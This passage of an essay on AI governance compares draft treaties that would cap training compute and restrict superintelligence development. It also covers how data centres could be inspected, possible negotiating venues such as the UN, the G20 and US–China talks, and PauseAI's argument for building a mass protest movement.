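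In 2020 Ben Pace had given opponents of autonomous weapons the opposite advice, to work out a usable proposal before campaigning. His objection also applies to FLI's statement, which did not say who would decide whether scientists broadly agree or how anyone would measure public support. One signatory said that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, although its text calls for a prohibition. Vague wording helped FLI gather people who disagree, but a government that took up the idea would have to settle the questions the signatories had avoided.

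FLI's 2015 letter on autonomous weapons and its 2025 statement on superintelligence each left out the other's subject. The organisers of the red lines call, by contrast, brought the two subjects together.

No government has adopted the prohibition. Alongside the statement, FLI published a survey in which 5 per cent of Americans supported developing AI without regulation, and 64 per cent thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until they have proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. The latter view is close to what the statement asks for, although the 64 per cent combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban.

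### Draft treaties on advanced AI

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing details. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a short draft treaty that would forbid the largest AI training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a much longer draft that explains the reasons for each article.

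Both drafts limit the computation that developers may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

| | Draft of 2023 | Draft of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
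| **First members** | Any two states that ratify it | The United States and China |
| **Forbidden training** | Above 10²⁴ operations | Above 10²⁴ operations |
| **Supervised training** | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations |
| **Inspection** | States report large stocks of advanced chips and negotiate rules for outside investigators | Monitoring of every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s |
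| **Decisions** | Yearly conferences in Geneva, with no voting rule | Consensus of a council that starts with two members |

A compute threshold is easier to negotiate than a definition of "autonomous" because diplomats can settle on a figure between two proposed numbers, even when the numbers are far apart. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that their lowest thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference.

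Scher and colleagues also avoided the problem that the British government's definition had caused in Geneva. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No such system exists, so a ban on superintelligence alone would forbid nothing today. Their draft therefore treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever purpose the developer states.

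#### Who joins first

Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it. That would let willing governments begin quickly, as they did with landmines, but two countries without any leading AI companies could bring it into force and change very little.

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because most of the leading developers are there. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else by offering access to chips and security promises and, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

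Scholefield and colleagues found a similar order of priorities at PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The group would involve the United States and China first, then the European Union. In Geneva, campaigners had won over most of the world's governments but not the United States or Russia. Scher and colleagues give a simple reason for starting with the strongest countries, which is that the AI companies are there, although the approach looks like a lesson from the failure in Geneva.

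#### How members decide

The Executive Council in the 2025 draft acts only by consensus, the rule that campaigners blame for their troubles in Geneva. But the council would begin with two members, compared with 128 in the CCW, and any treaty between the United States and China would need the consent of both anyway.

The draft also makes a veto less damaging. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits on training immediately, and the change would expire after 30 days unless the council agreed to keep it. The CCW has no similar procedure. Speed would matter because, according to two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues, limits on training computation may need revising every couple of months. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons met for only ten days in 2025, according to SIPRI.

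The veto remains dangerous when China or the United States is the suspect. The council would have to agree unanimously to any surprise inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and the draft allows members to act on the intelligence they gather. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop someone from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that saying so openly would deter cheating and limit abuse. But a government might well refuse to sign a treaty that gives its rivals advance permission to attack it.

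Smaller countries have another reason to object, because they could suggest amendments but not vote on them. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. According to one study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Governments outside the council might see a treaty run by Washington and Beijing in the same way.

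#### Where the precedents come from

The drafters borrowed mostly from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Miotti names the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models. Scher and colleagues took the opening of their draft from the non-proliferation treaty and the surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also cite the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a 1922 agreement that limited the size of battleships.

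Scher and colleagues mention the CCW for its ban on blinding lasers, not for its talks on autonomous weapons. They present the ban as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before it exists. The precedent is weak, because the article they quote forbids countries to use or transfer the lasers but not to develop them. They recognise part of this problem and say their own treaty must be stricter, since a single superintelligence built by accident could be fatal.

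Hatz confirms that nuclear precedents are popular. She found 43 works that draw lessons from them for governing AI, and many discuss an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Her review cannot show how often researchers use autonomous weapons as a precedent instead, because she looked only for works about nuclear technology and excluded those that proposed extending existing agreements to AI weapons.

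She also argues that a precedent can be useful even if it isn't a model to copy. Studying the Baruch Plan, for instance, can teach people what to avoid. The talks on autonomous weapons could do the same, and they concern AI, involve many of the same governments and are much more recent. Their absence from the drafts suggests that the drafters looked for treaties that had worked and paid less attention to talks that had not produced one.

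Some researchers recommend a framework convention for AI, a popular design in which governments first agree on general principles and later add protocols with specific rules. Scholefield and colleagues give the UN climate convention as an example. The CCW has the same structure, and its members have failed for more than a decade to add a protocol on autonomous weapons. The researchers suggest listing the AI protocols in advance, with dates for negotiating them, but this would help only if the members felt bound by the dates.

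Robert Trager provides a closer link between the two fields. In 2022 he wanted governments to stop autonomous weapons from spreading before trying to ban them. The next year he and several colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether countries regulate AI properly. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Both proposals used access to technology as a lever. He also signed the red lines call.

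### Inspecting data centres and drones

A treaty is easier to enforce when inspectors can see what it forbids. An inspector who opens a small drone may find a camera and a computer, but a human pilot needs the camera too, and the computer may only keep the drone steady. Whether the drone can choose its own target depends on its software. An army is unlikely to let foreigners read its code, and even if it did, it could install different code soon after they left.

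Training one of the most advanced AI models, by contrast, takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100 chips, or their equivalent, is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

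The chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They could not do this for small drones, whose parts are widely sold.

The proposed limit of 16 chips comes from a simple calculation. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Running at half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they would take:

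- **10²² operations:** about 7.3 days
- **10²⁴ operations:** about two years

Someone with 16 undeclared chips would therefore need a week to reach the level that requires supervision, but two years to reach the forbidden level.

Inspectors at a data centre would still have to determine whether its chips were training a new model or running an old one. The same chips can do both, and the draft allows the second. Scher and colleagues suggest measuring electricity use, repeating some of the declared work to check it, and connecting the chips with slower cables, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does. Better security built into the chips might take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off.

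Hatz reports other differences from nuclear inspections. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. A trained model is a file, and inspectors cannot take it back once someone has released a copy online.

The greatest weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. The forbidden level is 100 times the supervised one, so at that rate, training a model that now takes the forbidden amount would take only the supervised amount in about 4.2 years. After that, someone could train an equally capable model without permission, using 16 chips for a week.

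This is why the draft also restricts research on better training methods. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, and their work would start to resemble searching a drone for forbidden code. It might be manageable while few people had the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

Advances in AI have made this harder since they wrote. They warned that if AI could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what existing models were doing as well as the training of new ones. In August 2025 they did not think models had clearly reached that point. A year later, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. A treaty signed now would need more intrusive inspections than the draft describes.

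Some opponents of autonomous weapons had also shifted their focus from controlling software to controlling hardware. At Tegmark's house in 2019, they discussed a minimum weight for autonomous weapons, which an inspector can check with a scale. The drafters of AI treaties mostly took the idea of controlling hardware from nuclear treaties, which limit access to uranium and plutonium. The two groups probably arrived at the idea separately.

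### Where governments might negotiate

Advocates can now take a proposal to several bodies, whereas opponents of autonomous weapons spent most of their time on one. None of these bodies is negotiating a treaty on superintelligence.

The UN has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and an Independent Scientific Panel on AI. The organisers of the red lines call hoped that the panel would describe clear, verifiable red lines and that the Dialogue would then consult scientists, companies and campaigners about them. The panel could do some of the work that took up the early meetings on autonomous weapons, when few delegates knew the subject. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found progress on climate change required shared scientific understanding. But such understanding is not enough by itself, since delegates in Geneva understood autonomous weapons quite well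 after years of expert meetings and still disagreed about banning them.

Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to reach a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 has far fewer members than the CCW and includes the United States and China. However, it also includes Russia, works by consensus as the CCW does, and its declarations are not binding. Britain could probably get every member to say that humans should stay in control, but diplomats said much the same about weapons for years without agreeing on what it required.

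The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026 has moved faster. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Unlike the red lines call, the accord has a deadline that those who must meet it have accepted. But it covers no Chinese company, and its signatories can leave. Google dropped its self-imposed rule against building weapons after less than seven years.

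Direct talks between the United States and China come closest to what Scher and colleagues propose. In 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. At their summit in 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the need for guardrails on AI, according to the organisers of the red lines call. Scher and colleagues imagine the two governments starting with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and building up to a full treaty.

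The nuclear agreement is the closest the two powers have come to accepting a joint rule on autonomous weapons. It was easy to accept, since neither leader is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war. But both countries badly want advanced AI, so they would agree to limit it only if they became convinced they could not control it.

Direct talks are the most likely of these venues to produce meaningful limits, because they involve the two governments that could stop most of the leading developers. The British and UN efforts could prepare other countries to join later. The organisers of the red lines call also suggested a General Assembly resolution. That would be easier to win, but the resolution on autonomous weapons did not stop Russia from blocking negotiations a year later.

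### The argument for a mass movement

PauseAI, which signed the red lines call, thinks that all these efforts lack public pressure. Its organisers argued in 2026 that experts already brief politicians well and that many politicians believe them. But a politician who acts has to spend political capital and confront an industry that her own government wants to attract. If none of her voters writes to her about AI, she has little reason to act. The organisers say that a member of the European Parliament told them at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with them but needed more public support.

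The existing movement was very small. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, had groups in more than 15 countries, and expected its money to run out in October 2026. A London protest that it called the largest on AI safety so far drew 300 people. More than 50,000 people had signed FLI's statement, but signing took little time and did not commit them to do anything else.

Besides collecting more names, PauseAI's organisers want volunteers to train other volunteers, as Ella Baker did in the American civil rights movement. They cite the sociologist Doug McAdam, who studied applicants to a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and experience of organising. If the same is true of AI activism, convincing people that AI is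 dangerous will not be enough to make them act.

In 2017, Zach Freitas-Groff asked whether AI safety needed a grassroots movement and suggested supporting the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in the meantime. PauseAI makes a similar argument, but its organisers draw on the example of the civil rights movement and on research about protest. They concede that governments restricted human cloning without much public pressure, but think AI is different because companies and governments stand to gain much more from it.

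The weapons campaign provides some support for their view but also a serious objection to it. Stop Killer Robots has many member organisations but has never drawn crowds onto the streets, and it might have done better with them. But it won over most of the world's governments, and the remaining opponents included Russia, where a protest movement would have had little chance of changing policy. An AI treaty would need China, and PauseAI has no organised groups anywhere in Asia.

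Public pressure could do more in the United States, where many of the leading companies are based and politicians have to win elections. Scher and colleagues' estimate implies that if this pressure persuaded the American government to halt development on its own, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The pressure would achieve much more if it led American leaders to offer China a treaty instead.
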